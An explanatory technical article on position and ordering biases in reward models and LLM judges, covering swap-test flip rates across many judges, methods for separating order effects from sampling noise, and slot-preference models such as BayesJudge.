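# Position and Ordering Effects in Reward Models and LLM Judges

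## What are learned evaluators, and where can order affect them?

A learned evaluator is a trained model that scores or compares the outputs of other models. Developers of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, need a very large number of these judgments to train models towards better answers, pick one answer out of several, and rank models against each other. People can supply the judgments, but that takes time and money, so learned evaluators now do much of the judging.

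The two main kinds of learned evaluator are scalar reward models and LLM judges. A scalar reward model is a language model with an added output layer that gives one number for a prompt and a response. An LLM judge is a language model that is given instructions in ordinary language and writes out a score or a verdict. Both should respond to what an answer says, but both can also respond to position, such as which of two answers comes first, which option heads a list, or whether a mistake falls in the first sentence or the last. Any change in a score or verdict caused by position is a position effect, and a position effect that systematically favours one position is position bias.

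### How a scalar reward model produces its number

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *Lecture 1* of a course on training chatbots, Lambert describes how the model produces an answer by repeatedly predicting the next token from the tokens so far. At each token, the network computes a hidden state, a long list of numbers that encodes what the model has extracted from the text so far. This hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it.

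To build a scalar reward model, developers take a language model, remove the layer that turns hidden states into next-token predictions, and put in a layer that turns a hidden state into a single number. They feed in the prompt followed by the response and read the number at the last token, usually a special marker for the end of the text. If $h_{\text{last}}$ is the hidden state there and $w$ a list of learned weights, the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$ is

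$$r(x,y) = w \cdot h_{\text{last}}.$$

The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) treats the hidden state at the last position as a representation of the entire sequence. This is a natural choice because only that state can draw on the complete response. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) still describes this design as typical.

The training data are preference pairs, each made of two responses to one prompt and a label saying which is better. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects the label to the two rewards:

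$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give each response a 50% chance of winning, a gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response about 73%, and a gap of 2 gives it about 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the labelled winners probable under this formula. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that adding the same constant to every reward leaves every probability unchanged. A reward of 4.2 therefore means nothing by itself, and a position effect does harm only when it changes one response's reward relative to another's.

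Standard training constrains a reward model's output only at the last token. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) proves that a model trained this way may give arbitrary scores to unfinished responses. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, tested this on seven reward models of the ordinary design. Given complete responses, the models picked the better one in 84% to 94% of pairs. Given only the first half of each response, they did so in 48% to 60%, where guessing gives 50%. When Nikulkov added training terms that tied the output at every token to the final reward, the largest model rose from 60.1% to 88.9% on half responses and kept its accuracy on complete ones, so missing information does not explain most of the drop.

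An ordinary reward model gives a single score at the end of the text, computed from the last hidden state. That state can draw on all the earlier text, but nothing in the design guarantees that every part counts equally. Process reward models, which *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) discusses alongside the ordinary kind, score intermediate steps of a solution. They usually need step-level labels, which are expensive.

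### How an LLM judge produces its verdict

An LLM judge receives a prompt containing instructions, the user's question and the material to assess, and it generates text from which a program extracts the verdict, so it needs no extra layer. When developers train on such verdicts, the judge is usually called a generative reward model, and *RRC* (2026) lists generative and scalar models as the two mainstream types of reward model. Papers use these terms differently. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) counts the LLM judge as the most common generative reward model, while *RightDiff* (2026) reserves "judge" for off-the-shelf models with no training for the task.

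In the pairwise format, the judge compares two answers. A well-known example is the prompt for MT-Bench, a chat benchmark from 2023. It gives the judge a question and two answers labelled A and B, and asks for a short explanation followed by a verdict of A, B or tie. It also tells the judge not to let the order of the answers influence the decision, so its designers already expected order to bias the verdict.

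In the single-response format, the judge sees one answer and scores it. The format's practical weakness is ties. Huang, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Long-form RewardBench* that judges often gave different responses the same score, and that the same judges did better in the list format, where they saw all the candidates at once and chose one. In most of that benchmark, the list holds one good answer and three worse ones.

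A rubric is a written list of criteria or score descriptions that a judge applies to a response. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) uses two rubric layouts. In the first, the rubric names a single criterion and describes what each score from 1 to 5 means, and the judge writes feedback and then a score. In the second, the rubric lists several criteria, and the judge gives a number for each with no explanation. Xu and colleagues observe that the first layout is in effect a multiple-choice question, with the score descriptions as the options.

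Judges trained mostly on one format can fail on another. Huang and colleagues tested three judges that other developers had fine-tuned, mostly on pairs. When asked to score single responses, these judges gave invalid output in 47% to 74% of cases. Neither scalar models nor LLM judges are better at every task. The top scalar model on the benchmark, with only 3 billion parameters, scored 74.9%, and GPT-4.1, used as a judge, scored 74.6%. On mathematical reasoning, most scalar models stayed near 70%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a judge, scored 90.2%. These models date from 2024 and 2025, but the results give developers a reason to keep using both kinds.

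### What people do with the scores

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model, called the policy, on a reward learned from people's preferences. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI set out the standard three steps in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). First, they fine-tuned GPT-3 on example answers. Next, contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and the researchers trained a scalar reward model on pairs taken from these rankings. Finally, the reward model scored the policy's answers to prompts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty for drifting from the starting model keeps the policy close to text that the reward model scores accurately. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI supplies the preferences instead of people, so an LLM judge's position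 effects can enter at the labelling step.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from a known result about the RLHF objective: the best policy is the starting model with the probability of each response multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaled, where $\beta$ is the strength of the drift penalty. Let $\rho$ be the probability that the best policy gives a response, divided by the probability that the starting model gives it. Solving for the reward then yields

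$$r = \beta \log \rho + c,$$

where $c$ depends on the prompt but not on the response. The term $c$ cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, because only the gap between two rewards counts. Developers can then train the policy directly on preference pairs, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The evaluator does its work beforehand, by labelling the pairs. *RightDiff*, for example, reports training one 7-billion-parameter model on preferences from several sources, among them scalar reward models and judgments by GPT-4o. In ordinary DPO the data set is fixed, so a label that a position effect got wrong stays wrong for the whole run. Lambert reports that reinforcement learning usually comes out slightly ahead of DPO, but that developers still use DPO widely because it is simple.

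In best-of-N sampling, the developer samples N responses to a prompt, scores them, and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing any model. Lambert contrasts this with rejection sampling, which goes on to fine-tune the model on the winners. Suppose four responses score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, so the user gets the first. A position effect that favors the third response would have to add more than 0.2 to its score to change which response the user gets. Small effects are therefore most likely to change the result when the top scores are close.

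Benchmarks often use an LLM judge to compare each answer from a new model with one from a fixed reference model, then report the new model's share of wins. Researchers also use evaluators to help build benchmarks for other evaluators. For the non-mathematical parts of Long-form RewardBench, Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o score the candidate responses and Gemini 2.5 Pro check the resulting pairs, so a position effect in either judge could affect the answer key.

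### Three places where order enters

Suppose a user asks for three facts about the Moon, and two responses come back.

- Response P: "The Moon orbits the Earth in about 27 days. It has almost no atmosphere. It is larger than the Earth."
- Response Q: "The Moon is smaller than the Earth. It is rocky. It has craters."

Suppose a pairwise judge compares two responses, P and Q, and P ends with a false statement. The judge has to receive them in some order, either P then Q or Q then P. A candidate answer's slot is its place in the judge's prompt. A list of four candidates has four slots and 24 possible orders.

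Order can also affect a judge that scores P alone against a rubric, because the rubric itself has an order. The score descriptions may run from "1: mostly wrong" up to "5: fully correct", or from 5 down to 1. If the rubric asks about accuracy and clarity, either may come first. Xu and colleagues found that the order of the score descriptions and the order of the criteria both shift scores.

The last place where order can affect an evaluator is inside the response. P could have made the same claims with the error moved to the front: "The Moon is larger than the Earth. It orbits the Earth in about 27 days. It has almost no atmosphere."

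| What stands in an order | Evaluators it can affect | Who sets the order |
|---|---|---|
| Competing answers | Judges in the pairwise and list formats | The evaluation designer |
| Score options or criteria | Judges with a rubric | The evaluation designer |
| Content inside one response | All, including scalar reward models | The policy |

The order of slots or rubric lists carries no information about the quality of the answer, so any dependence on it is an error. The order of content within an answer, however, can affect its quality. A reader in a hurry is better served by an answer that opens with its conclusion, and shuffling the steps of a proof breaks it. An evaluator that scores those versions differently may be right to do so. The Moon example avoids this problem because its three facts can come in any order. Experiments need to avoid it too. Huang and colleagues did so by planting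 a specific error at varying points in responses of different lengths and checking how well evaluators detected it. Accuracy depended on the error's position.

The designer of an evaluation writes the judge's prompt, so they can shuffle the order of slots, score options and criteria, or average the results over several orders, which takes extra calls to the judge. The order of sentences within a response is produced by the policy, and changing it would change the response being evaluated. If some arrangement of the same content earns a higher score, training on that score pushes the policy towards that arrangement, whether or not it helps the reader.

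The basic check for slot effects is the swap test, in which the judge compares the same two answers twice, with their slots exchanged the second time. The flip rate is the share of pairs whose preferred answer changes after the swap, and position consistency is one minus the flip rate. A judge that picks P when P comes first and Q when Q comes first has flipped. A scalar reward model that scores each response separately cannot flip, because neither score depends on the other response, but it may still give P a different reward when the false sentence moves to the front.

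## How often does an LLM judge change its verdict when two answers swap places?

In published swap tests, judges change their verdict on 7% to 88% of pairs. The rate depends most on which model is judging and how close the two answers are in quality.

Researchers have known about the problem since 2023. That year, Zheng and colleagues introduced MT-Bench in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They showed the judge each pair of answers in both orders and declared a tie when the two verdicts disagreed. Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, showed that the order of the answers alone could change which of two models won a comparison. They also found fewer conflicting verdicts when the two answers' scores were further apart, and later studies have confirmed this.

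### Fifteen judges on two benchmarks

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger test in *Judging the Judges*. They collected more than 150,000 judgments from 15 judges in the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families, using 22 tasks and answers from about 40 models. Eight of the tasks came from MT-Bench and cover chat topics such as writing, mathematics and role-play. The other 14 came from DevBench, a software design benchmark, and each applies one criterion to one kind of design document.

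On MT-Bench, each judge compared the answers of 30 models with those of Vicuna-13B, an early open chatbot, on 80 questions. On DevBench, each judge compared the answers of 10 models with human-written ones. Each judge evaluated every pair in both orders, for a total of 4,800 judgments on MT-Bench and 2,240 on DevBench.

The table gives position consistency for eight judges, including two from a supplementary test of open models. The direction score runs from −1, for a judge that picks the first answer every time, to +1, for one that picks the second every time. A score of 0 means the flips favour neither position.

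| Judge | Consistency, MT-Bench | Consistency, DevBench | Direction, MT-Bench | Direction, DevBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82% | 83% | +0.02 | −0.13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82% | 76% | +0.01 | +0.22 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80% | 89% | −0.05 | −0.03 |
| GPT-4o | 76% | 80% | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79% | 12% | +0.05 | +0.88 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 57% | 66% | +0.30 | −0.05 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 57% | 23% | +0.18 | +0.75 |
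| Qwen2.5 7B | 55% | 54% | −0.21 | −0.45 |

On MT-Bench, even the most consistent judges, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, changed their verdict on 18% of pairs when the answers swapped places. Chance variation explains little of this, because the better judges nearly always gave the same verdict when given the same prompt again.

A judge that was consistent on one benchmark was not always consistent on the other. Llama 4 Scout was about as consistent as Llama 3.3 70B on chat questions, but on software design it picked the second answer almost regardless of the answers' content. The subject matter may not be the whole reason, because Shi and colleagues used each benchmark's own prompt and only one benchmark allowed ties.

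Rankings of judges by consistency also shifted between tasks within a benchmark. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o was more consistent than GPT-4 on coding questions but less consistent on the other tasks. On DevBench, GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro were all more consistent than GPT-4 on architecture design, while GPT-4 was the most consistent on sequence diagrams, which show how the parts of a program exchange messages.

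### Close pairs flip most

Shi and colleagues fitted a regression that predicted consistency from the judge, the task, the model that wrote the answer, the quality gap between the answers and several measures of length. They removed each variable in turn to see how much worse the fit became. On MT-Bench, removing the quality gap worsened the fit as much as removing the judge's identity, and about ten times as much as removing the task. On DevBench, the judge's identity mattered about six times as much as the quality gap, and the task dropped out of the regression. Answer length made almost no difference to consistency on either benchmark.

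The quality-gap result needs some caution because Shi and colleagues calculated the gap from the same verdicts they used to count flips. They measured it as the distance between a model's win rate and 50%, counting each flipped pair as half a win. If a judge flips on 40% of pairs, the win rate must lie between 20% and 80%, so the measured gap cannot exceed 30 points. Frequent flips therefore produce small gaps even between answers of very different quality, and this arithmetic effect accounts for some of the link between close pairs and flips.

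A second study, *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), avoids this difficulty by controlling in advance how close the answers are in quality. Its test suite, SAGE, has 650 questions and two sets of answers, with six answers per question in each set. The answers in the easy set came from six models of very different ability, from Gemini 2.5 Pro down to a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all the answers in the hard set. Each judge compared all 15 pairs per question in both orders, for a total of 19,500 judgments per set.

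| Judge | Inconsistent pairs, easy set | Inconsistent pairs, hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 12.6% | 38.8% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 16.4% | 50.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 57.3% |
| People | 14.5% | 33.2% |

Across the 13 judges in the study, inconsistency roughly tripled from the easy set to the hard one. The style of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which wrote the hard answers, does not seem to be the cause. When Feng and colleagues had a large Qwen model write them instead, Qwen3 4B's inconsistency rate only moved from 38.8% to 38.6%.

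The flip rate on the hard set better reflects what happens in training. In reinforcement learning and best-of-N sampling, the candidates all come from one model, so the judge mostly compares answers of similar quality. A flip rate measured on a benchmark of strong models against weak ones will understate how often the verdict flips in these settings.

The human figures come from 20 graduate students and a sample of 50 questions. A different person judged each order, so the figures include disagreement between people as well as any effect of order. They still show that some of the hard pairs are difficult for anyone to tell apart.

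Feng and colleagues also ran a smaller check on 1,120 pairs, where the inconsistency rate was 76.2% for Llama 3 8B, 44.4% for Qwen3 4B and 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Qwen3 4B's rate in the paper was therefore 12.6%, 38.8% or 44.4%, depending on which pairs it judged.

### Long documents and legal arguments

The answers in most judge benchmarks are at most a few hundred tokens long. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, tested judges on creative writing averaging about 3,500 tokens per piece and medical reviews averaging about 4,800. The benchmark has 526 comparisons of creative writing and 180 of medical reviews, which is consistent with showing 263 and 90 pairs in both orders.

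| Judge | Flip rate, creative writing | Flip rate, medical reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 10.6% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, without thinking | 16.0% | 21.1% |
| GLM-5.1 | 17.9% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, with thinking | 21.3% | 37.8% |
| Qwen3-Max | 43.0% | 38.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.0% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.0% | 45.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.7% | 48.9% |

With only 90 medical pairs, each rate in the last column could be off by about 10 points either way. The differences between judges are still far too large to be due to chance. Even a recent model, GPT-5.2, flipped on about half of the pairs.

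Length may not be the cause, because these comparisons were also hard to judge. Averaged over all judges and prompts, the judges agreed with the expert verdict on 58% of the creative-writing comparisons and 50% of the medical ones, where guessing gives 50%. A judge that cannot identify the better answer has little besides position on which to base its verdict. To isolate the effect of length, someone would have to shorten the same documents and repeat the swap test.

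A consistent judge can still often disagree with people. On creative writing, Kimi-K2.6 had the lowest flip rate but agreed with the human preference only 56% of the time. Qwen3-Max flipped four times as often and agreed 59% of the time.

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested LLM judges on opposing legal arguments. They took 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the human judges had disagreed, and had GPT-4o argue one side and GPT-5.1 the other. Twenty judge set-ups read the facts and both arguments and chose a winner, then did so again with the parties and their arguments in reverse order.

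Reversing the order of the two answers changed the verdict in 11% of trials for Gemini 3.1 Pro and in 58% for GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning. GPT-5.1 changed its verdict in 14% to 17% of trials and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 16% to 18%, depending on how much reasoning they did. These percentages are consistent with about 116 trials per judge, which is too few for the small differences among Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to mean much.

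Suttle and Lillis chose this pair of advocates because GPT-5.1 usually argued much better than GPT-4o. That gap should have made the decisions less sensitive to order, so two equally good advocates might well produce more reversals.

More reasoning did not reliably reduce reversals. It cut GPT-5 nano's reversal rate from 58% to 31%, but Qwen3-32B changed more verdicts with thinking mode on than off, both in the legal cases and on the long documents.

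These swap tests did not include the strongest models available at the end of 2026. For three models somewhat newer than those tested, accuracy figures give an upper limit on the flip rate. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge 400 pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark for evaluators, with the better answer randomly placed first or second. The three models were right 91% to 93% of the time.

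When a judge flips on a pair, it is right in one order and wrong in the other, so its error rate, averaged over both orders, must be at least half its flip rate. These judges had error rates of 7% to 9%, so they flipped on at most 14% to 18% of the pairs, apart from sampling error. On 300 pairs from a safety data set, the same three judges averaged only 71% accuracy, which puts a much weaker limit of 58% on their flip rate.

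### Do judges prefer the first answer?

The position an LLM judge favours varies with the judge and the benchmark. On MT-Bench, 11 of the 15 judges that Shi and colleagues tested favoured the second answer, though several did so only slightly. On DevBench, eight favoured the second answer and six the first, excluding one judge that produced too few valid verdicts. Four judges, including GPT-4, favoured different positions on the two benchmarks.

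Results on the legal cases are similarly mixed. Suttle and Lillis found a statistically significant preference for one position in eight of their 20 judge set-ups, where chance alone would produce about one. Three of the eight favoured the party presented first, and the other five favoured the party presented second.

Hossain and colleagues measured the direction of the bias in another way, by comparing a judge's accuracy when the better answer was in slot A with its accuracy when that answer was in slot B. They tested five small open models with two prompts each, and the two accuracies differed by more than 10 percentage points for all ten of these judges. Qwen favoured slot A, as did Llama when prompted to compare the answers directly. Phi favoured slot B, as did Gemma with the same direct prompt.

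Mistral had the largest gap: it was right 96.7% of the time when the better answer was in slot A and 26.5% of the time when the better answer was in slot B. If the better answer is in each slot equally often, Mistral picks slot A on about 85% of pairs. Its overall accuracy would be about 62%, which would make it look like a mediocre judge without showing how strongly it favors slot A.

A judge can also flip often without favouring either slot overall. In the legal cases, GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning reversed 58% of its decisions, yet it chose the party presented first 51% of the time, so its reversals must have split almost evenly between favouring the first slot and favouring the second. Mistral Small reversed 35% of its decisions but chose the party presented first only 35% of the time, so about nine in ten of its reversals favoured the second slot. A developer who checked only whether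 the two slots won equally often would pass GPT-5 nano and reject Mistral Small, although order changed more of GPT-5 nano's decisions.

Studies also differ in what they count as inconsistent. Feng and colleagues count a pair as inconsistent if a win in one order becomes a tie in the other. Chen and colleagues count only pairs where the judge picks the same slot twice. The legal judges could not declare a tie, even in close cases. The same judge could get a different rate under each rule, even on the same pairs.

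### Lists of more than two answers

Three answers can appear in six orders and five answers in 120, so testing every order soon takes a lot of computation. Shi and colleagues tested three orders for each list of three answers, so that every answer appeared once in each position. They called a judge consistent on a list only if it chose the same winner all three times.

On MT-Bench, consistency fell from 82% for pairs to 67% for lists of three with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 76% to 68% with GPT-4o, and from 62% to 55% with Gemini 1.5 Pro. It fell furthest with GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 70% to 34%. Some decline is expected because a judge has to make the same choice three times instead of twice. Ignoring ties, a judge that guessed at random would be consistent on half of all pairs but on only one in nine lists of three. By that standard, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o did well on the longer lists. The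 test covered only four judges and nine answer-writing models, so it is weak evidence about lists of ten or twenty.

The direction scores for lists are harder to interpret. Three of the four judges appeared to favour later answers, but Shi and colleagues counted both the second and third slots as "later". A judge whose choices were spread evenly across the three slots would pick a later one two times out of three and would seem to have the same preference.

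Order mattered much less in a study where the judge ranked five answers at a time. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) compared five versions of Llama 3.1 8B, some of them trained on the preferences of people chosen by lot to represent the US population. GPT-5.2 ranked the five answers to each of 3,000 questions five times, with the answers in a new random order each time, which gave 15,000 rankings.

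The repeated rankings agreed closely, with an average Kendall correlation of 0.776. This correlation is the share of answer pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Two rankings of the answers to the same question therefore disagreed on about 11% of pairs on average.

That figure also puts an upper limit on the effect of order. When a list is shuffled twice, any two answers swap their relative order half the time. Even if every disagreement came from those swaps, GPT-5.2 would have changed its preference on at most 22% of the swapped pairs, and some of the disagreement must be ordinary variation between runs.

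In the study by Chen and colleagues, the same model changed its verdict on 46% of the creative-writing pairs and 56% of the medical ones. Differences in quality probably explain part of the contrast. One of the five Llama versions had not been fine-tuned and consistently came last, so four of the ten possible pairs in each list included a clearly weaker model. But other pairs were close. The version trained with representative weights beat the one trained on the unweighted data only 52% of the time.

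## How can a position effect be measured and separated from noise?

A flip in a swap test can come from the new order or from chance. Language models usually pick each token partly at random, so a judge may give different verdicts on the same prompt. Shi and colleagues use three measures to tell these causes apart.

- Repetition stability: give the judge an identical prompt several times, take the share of runs that produce the most common verdict, and average over prompts.
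- Position consistency: one minus the flip rate.
- Preference fairness: the direction score, negative for a lean towards the first slot and positive for a lean towards the second.

### Two judges with the same flip rate

Suppose two judges each take a swap test on 100 pairs.

| Result | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer wins in both orders | 60 | 60 |
| First slot wins both times | 30 | 20 |
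| Second slot wins both times | 10 | 20 |
| Position consistency | 60% | 60% |
| Preference fairness | −0.20 | 0 |

Shi and colleagues define preference fairness with a fairly long formula, but for pairs it reduces to a subtraction. If the first slot wins both times on $F$ pairs out of $N$, and the second slot does so on $S$ pairs, the score is

$$\frac{S-F}{N}.$$

The score's absolute value can't exceed the flip rate, so comparing the two shows how one-sided the flips are. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o flipped on 24% of pairs and scored −0.12, so it chose the first slot in both orders on about 18% of pairs and the second slot on 6%. On DevBench, Claude 3 Haiku flipped on 77% of pairs and scored +0.75, so nearly every flip favoured the second slot.

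Judge Y's result could arise without any position effect. Suppose Y always picks the same response on 20 pairs and picks at random on the other 80, regardless of order. Two random picks disagree about which response is better half the time, so Y's verdict flips on about 40 pairs, with about 20 favoring the first slot in both orders and about 20 favoring the second. The swap test would give the same numbers if Y were deterministic and always picked the first slot on 20 pairs and the second slot on another 20.

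Giving Y each pair twice in the same order distinguishes the coin-tossing judge, which would change its verdict on about 40 pairs, from the deterministic judge, which would change none.

Judge X's flips, by contrast, split 30–10, whereas noise alone would favor neither side. In sets of 40 fair coin tosses, a split at least that uneven occurs about once in 450 sets. Order almost certainly causes some of X's flips, but determining how many would require repeated runs.

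### Subtracting the noise

Let $p$ be the probability that a given answer wins when it comes first, and $q$ the probability that it wins when it comes second. The chance of a flip in a swap test is $p(1-q)+q(1-p)$. Two runs in the same order disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$ or $2q(1-q)$, depending on the order, and the average of these is $p(1-p)+q(1-q)$. Subtracting this average from the chance of a flip leaves

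$$(p-q)^2.$$

The flip rate that remains after subtracting the noise therefore equals the squared change in an answer's chance of winning when the order is swapped, averaged over pairs. If order does not change any answer's chance of winning, the remainder is zero, however noisy the judge is.

Shi and colleagues ran each prompt in their stability test three times, on a sample of questions. With three runs and two options, a judge that chooses at random has an average stability of 0.75, so a score of 0.9 is less impressive than it looks. In this setup, a stability of $s$ means that two runs of the same prompt disagree in a fraction $2(1-s)$ of cases.

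GPT-4's stability on MT-Bench was 0.97, which implies that noise alone would produce disagreement on about 6% of pairs. Its flip rate was 18%, so order still accounts for most of its flips. GPT-4o's stability rounded to 1.00, so noise explains almost none of its 24% flip rate. For Gemini 1.0 Pro, the implied disagreement from noise was 22% and the flip rate was 43%. Noise therefore accounts for a larger share of some judges' flips than a stability score close to 1 would suggest.

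Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, removed the randomness instead of estimating it. They ran four small open judges with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. No judge changed any verdict when they repeated 100 pairs in the same order. Each judge changed between 19 and 47 verdicts when they swapped the answers, so order must have caused all of these changes.

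### A study of two commercial judges

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini compare two answers of deliberately similar quality to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question. Yagubyan's "flip rate" is the share of runs that disagree with the majority verdict on a question, so it is not comparable with the flip rate of a swap test. If 14% of runs on a question disagree with the majority, about 24% of randomly chosen pairs of runs would give different verdicts.

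At temperature 1, where the model samples tokens according to their probabilities, an average of 13.6% of runs disagreed with the majority verdict on a question. This instability was concentrated in some questions. The median disagreement was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but each judge had eight questions out of 29 where it exceeded 20%. A single run matched the majority of the 50 runs 86.6% of the time, and reaching 95% agreement with that majority took 11 runs on average.

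The study shows how far one verdict can be trusted, but it cannot separate noise from order because Yagubyan shuffled the answers between runs. A judge with no randomness that always picked the first slot would look evenly split on every question if half the runs used each order. At temperature 0, which should remove the random choice, the minority share was still 2.8% for GPT-4o mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini. Yagubyan attributes this to small variations in the provider's computing systems, but order could equally explain it. On one question, GPT-4.1 mini had a 50% minority share, which is what a judge that always picked the same slot would produce.

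The paper also reports that GPT-4o mini favoured the first answer, based on "answer A" winning the majority on 21 of the 29 questions. But the orders were shuffled, so answer A was not always first. It was always GPT-4o mini's own output, and Yagubyan acknowledges that a preference for its own writing could explain part of the result. Running 25 comparisons in each order and reporting them separately would have shown whether the model favoured the first position and whether it favoured its own output, without adding comparisons.

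### A simple model of slot preference

The Bradley-Terry formula needs only one more term to describe a judge that likes a particular slot:

$$P(\text{first slot wins}) = \sigma(d+b).$$

Here $d$ is the judge's estimate of the quality gap between the answers, positive when the answer in the first slot is judged better, and $b$ is the judge's slot preference, positive for the first slot and negative for the second. Swapping the answers changes $d$ to $-d$ but leaves $b$ unchanged.

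When $d=1$ and $b=0.5$, the better answer wins 82% of the time if it comes first and 62% of the time if it comes second. If the judge samples its verdicts at these rates, it picks a different answer after the swap in 42% of tests. Its verdicts would also differ in 38% of repeated runs with the order unchanged, so order accounts for only 4 of the 42 percentage points.

A deterministic judge picks the first slot whenever $d+b$ is positive. It flips when the same slot wins both times, so $d+b$ and $-d+b$ must have the same sign. That happens only when

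$$|d| < |b|,$$

meaning that the quality gap is smaller than the slot preference. With $b=0.5$, a gap of 1 is safe and a gap of 0.3 produces a flip. This gives a simple reason why close pairs flip most in the swap tests.

If $b$ is the same for every pair, all the flips of a deterministic judge favour one slot. In Suttle and Lillis's legal cases, GPT-5 nano's flips split almost evenly between the slots, so the judge must be noisy or its slot preference must change from case to case.

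For a judge that samples its verdicts, the chance that the first slot wins in both orders, divided by the chance that the second slot does, is $e^{2b}$ under the model. The quality gap cancels out, so $b$ can be estimated without knowing which answers were better. Judge X chose the first slot in both orders for 30 pairs and the second slot in both orders for 10, which gives $b=\tfrac12\ln 3\approx 0.55$. Between two equally good answers, it would choose the first about 63% of the time. For judge Y, the estimate is zero.

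### Estimating slot preference with BayesJudge

*BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) builds this model into a method that combines verdicts from people and LLM judges. As new verdicts arrive, the method jointly estimates each pair's quality gap and tendency to end in a tie, each human rater's table of error rates, and each LLM judge's single slot preference.

The log-odds of an event are the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the probability of the alternative. In the model, the log-odds that answer P beats answer Q are $d+b$ when P comes first and $d-b$ when P comes second. Half the sum is $d$, the preference for P itself, and half the difference is $b$, the preference for the first slot. If P always comes first, we can estimate only $d+b$, so we can't tell whether a judge that picks P favors P or the first slot.

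Judges usually return a verdict without probabilities, so a single swapped pair provides little information about $b$. BayesJudge considers many candidate values of $b$ and, after each pair, gives more weight to those that make the observed verdicts likely. In a simulation with 1,000 pairs, it estimated $b$ at 0.02 for an unbiased judge and 2.80 for a judge built to favour the first slot.

Zhang and colleagues then tested three commercial models on pairs of summaries from SummEval, a data set with human ratings. The table shows their estimates doubled, because $b$ is twice the parameter they report.

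| Judge | Estimated $b$ | Chance that the first of two equal answers wins | First slot chosen both times | Second slot chosen both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.22 | 45% | 38 pairs | 68 pairs |
| GPT-4o mini | −1.14 | 24% | 27 pairs | 273 pairs |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −4.70 | 1% | 1 pair | 794 pairs |

The shortcut $b=\tfrac12\ln(F/S)$ gives −0.29, −1.16 and −3.34 from the counts in the last two columns. The methods nearly agree for the first two judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the first slot both times for only one pair, so the size of its preference is uncertain, but the direction is clear. DeepSeek-V4-Flash probably has a small preference for the second slot, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as effectively neutral. If the pairs were independent, a 68–38 split would arise by chance only about once in 200 tries.

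These numbers come from judges prompted to output a single letter, with no reasoning. BayesJudge also assumes that a judge's slot preference is constant across the data, but GPT-4 favored different slots on MT-Bench and DevBench, so an estimate of $b$ from one task may not apply to another.

### Reading the verdict too early

To save time, many evaluation tools use the model's probabilities for the first token of its reply instead of generating a full verdict. They pick whichever possible verdict, such as "A" or "B", is more probable, even if the model would have started with something else, such as "Let's compare the two".

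Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, compared this shortcut with verdicts from generated text. Their prompt asked for exactly one character, but on 12% to 49% of pairs from JudgeBench, a benchmark of mostly technical questions, three Qwen3 judges would have started with a token other than the requested character in at least one of the two orders.

The Qwen3 tests included 924 such pairs. The first-token verdict flipped on 89.7% of them and the generated verdict on 47.5%. In 827 of the 829 first-token flips, the judge chose the first slot both times. In terms of the slot-preference model, the judge has not yet computed the quality gap at the first token, so $d$ is close to zero and $b$ almost entirely determines the verdict.

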